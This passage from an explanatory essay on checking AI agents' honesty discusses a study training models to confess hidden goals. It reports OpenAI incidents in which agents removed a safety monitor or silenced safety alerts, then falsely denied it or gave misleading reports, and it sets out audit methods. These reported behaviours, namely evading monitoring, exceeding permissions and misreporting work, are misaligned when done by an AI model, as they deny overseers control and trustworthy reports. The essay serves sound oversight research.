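Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. With it, the model nearly always admitted the goal, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where there was none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. But half of the agents in this test had a hidden goal. If only 1 agent in 100 had one, a false-confession rate of 1% would make about half of all confessions false.

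Further questions revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, that share didn't change when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to tell. The training made the model more willing to admit its secret goals but didn't make it abandon them.

Two follow-up experiments help explain the result. In the first, the researchers trained the model to admit to false answers already in the conversation, without also training it to produce them. The model no longer revealed any details of its goals. In the second, they used very hard questions to which the model reliably gave the same wrong answer, so its apparent belief differed from the truth. Training the model to call those answers false, as the answer key required, removed most of the benefit, while training it to call them true, in line with its belief, preserved much of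 it.

The second experiment resembles the choice between the two reporters. Rewarding a model for matching an answer key may teach it to report what the key contains rather than what it believes. Honesty training should therefore use questions where the developer has good reason to think the key matches the model's beliefs.

It is less clear whether the method would expose a learned strategy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that goals acquired in training may behave differently from goals in a prompt, and that a model may pursue a goal without being able to describe it. The sales agent's prompt doesn't mention customers without advisers, so the agent might be unable to describe any strategy it learned for them. Confessing in these tests also meant disobeying the system prompt, and the training made the model less obedient in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt,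 the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before the training. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main reason for the confessions, but it may have contributed.

The wording of the questions also mattered. Asking about hidden goals worked best, and asking whether the model had done anything harmful worked worst. Some of the goals, such as booking expensive flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful.

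### An agent's false denial

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent doing ordinary engineering work had falsely reported its own actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes the case and quotes the company's report. While changing software for a user, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor meant to detect misaligned behaviour. It told the user that the work was done but did not mention the removal. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said that it had not.

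The agent removed the monitor and then falsely denied it. OpenAI also stated that the agent had considered whether to preserve the monitoring and had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken it, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the agent "lied", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. In its own report, OpenAI was more cautious about the cause, writing that "we don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

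A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false and intends to mislead. The agent's record is better evidence of knowledge than of intent, and even the knowledge is open to some doubt. The News International quotes the agent as saying that it "did not remove an enabled monitor". The agent may have classed the monitor as not enabled, in which case the answer was a mistake about a technical term. The answer could also be a deliberate evasion, and the quotation alone doesn't show which it was.

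The agent had also handed part of the job to a second agent, so it might have answered from an incomplete account of the work. This seems less likely, because Help Net Security reports that both agents had treated the instructions as permission. Alternatively, training may have rewarded reassuring reports at the end of a task, and the agent may have produced one out of habit. It would then have failed to report information it had, which is a failure of honesty but doesn't involve a plan to escape monitoring.

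The user was misinformed whichever explanation is correct, but what OpenAI should do depends on the explanation. If the model misunderstood its instructions, clearer ones might prevent the problem. If it has a habit of reassuring users, OpenAI should change the reward. If it tends to look for excuses to avoid monitoring, clearer instructions in one task would probably not stop it from doing so in others.

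OpenAI plans three kinds of test. The first, paired evaluations, could give an agent the same job twice, once with a safety monitor and once with an unimportant component that is just as easy to remove. If the agent removed both equally often and denied doing so equally often, a special aversion to monitoring would be unlikely to explain its behavior. The second would restart the agent many times from the same point to see how often it makes the same choice. The third would examine the agent's activations, which might show whether it represented its answer as false.

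### What makes a report checkable

An auditor can often check an agent's report without determining the agent's motive. The simplest way to check a report of what an agent did is to compare it with a log of actions that the agent can't edit. For example, a record of changes to the software would show whether the agent had removed a monitor.

The log has to cover what the auditor wants to know. In a second incident that OpenAI disclosed, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent silenced automatic safety alerts and then told a researcher only that it had sent no messages. This was true, and a log of sent messages would have confirmed it, but the researcher would still have been misled. An auditor should therefore look for important actions that the report omits as well as claims that the log contradicts.

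Logs are less useful for checking claims about reasons. If the sales agent reports that it chooses customers by their heating needs, its call records may fit that account even if it actually chooses customers without advisers, because those customers also tend to have urgent needs. The auditor has to change one factor and keep the other fixed, as in the hint experiments. Asking the agent for a prediction first helps, such as how many of 100 customers it would phone the same day if each of them gained an adviser and nothing else changed. If it predicts no difference and the calls fall from 70 to 20, the report is wrong, whether or not the agent was honest. This test can neither support nor refute a report too vague to predict anything, such as "I put customers first".

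A third check is to compare the report with one from another source. Asking the same model again is only a weak version of this. Li and colleagues repeated each interrogation ten times and counted a detail only if it appeared in at least half of the answers, which filters out random inventions but not a story that the model repeats every time. In a separate test, they began Claude Sonnet 4's answers with the opening words of a confession. The model had a secret goal and an innocent cover story, and it mentioned the cover story in 97–100% of the interrogations. A human simulator would be just as consistent, because it would report what the same judge would believe every time.

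Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they would go wrong for different reasons. The sales agent might deny pressing customers because training rewarded reassuring answers. A description of its activations might be wrong because the translator invents details, and an adapter might repeat a habit from its own training examples. None of these faults makes the other two likely, so if all three methods indicate that the agent presses customers without advisers, coincidence is a poor explanation. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the company has used all three as training signals, because the agent may have learned to satisfy them together.
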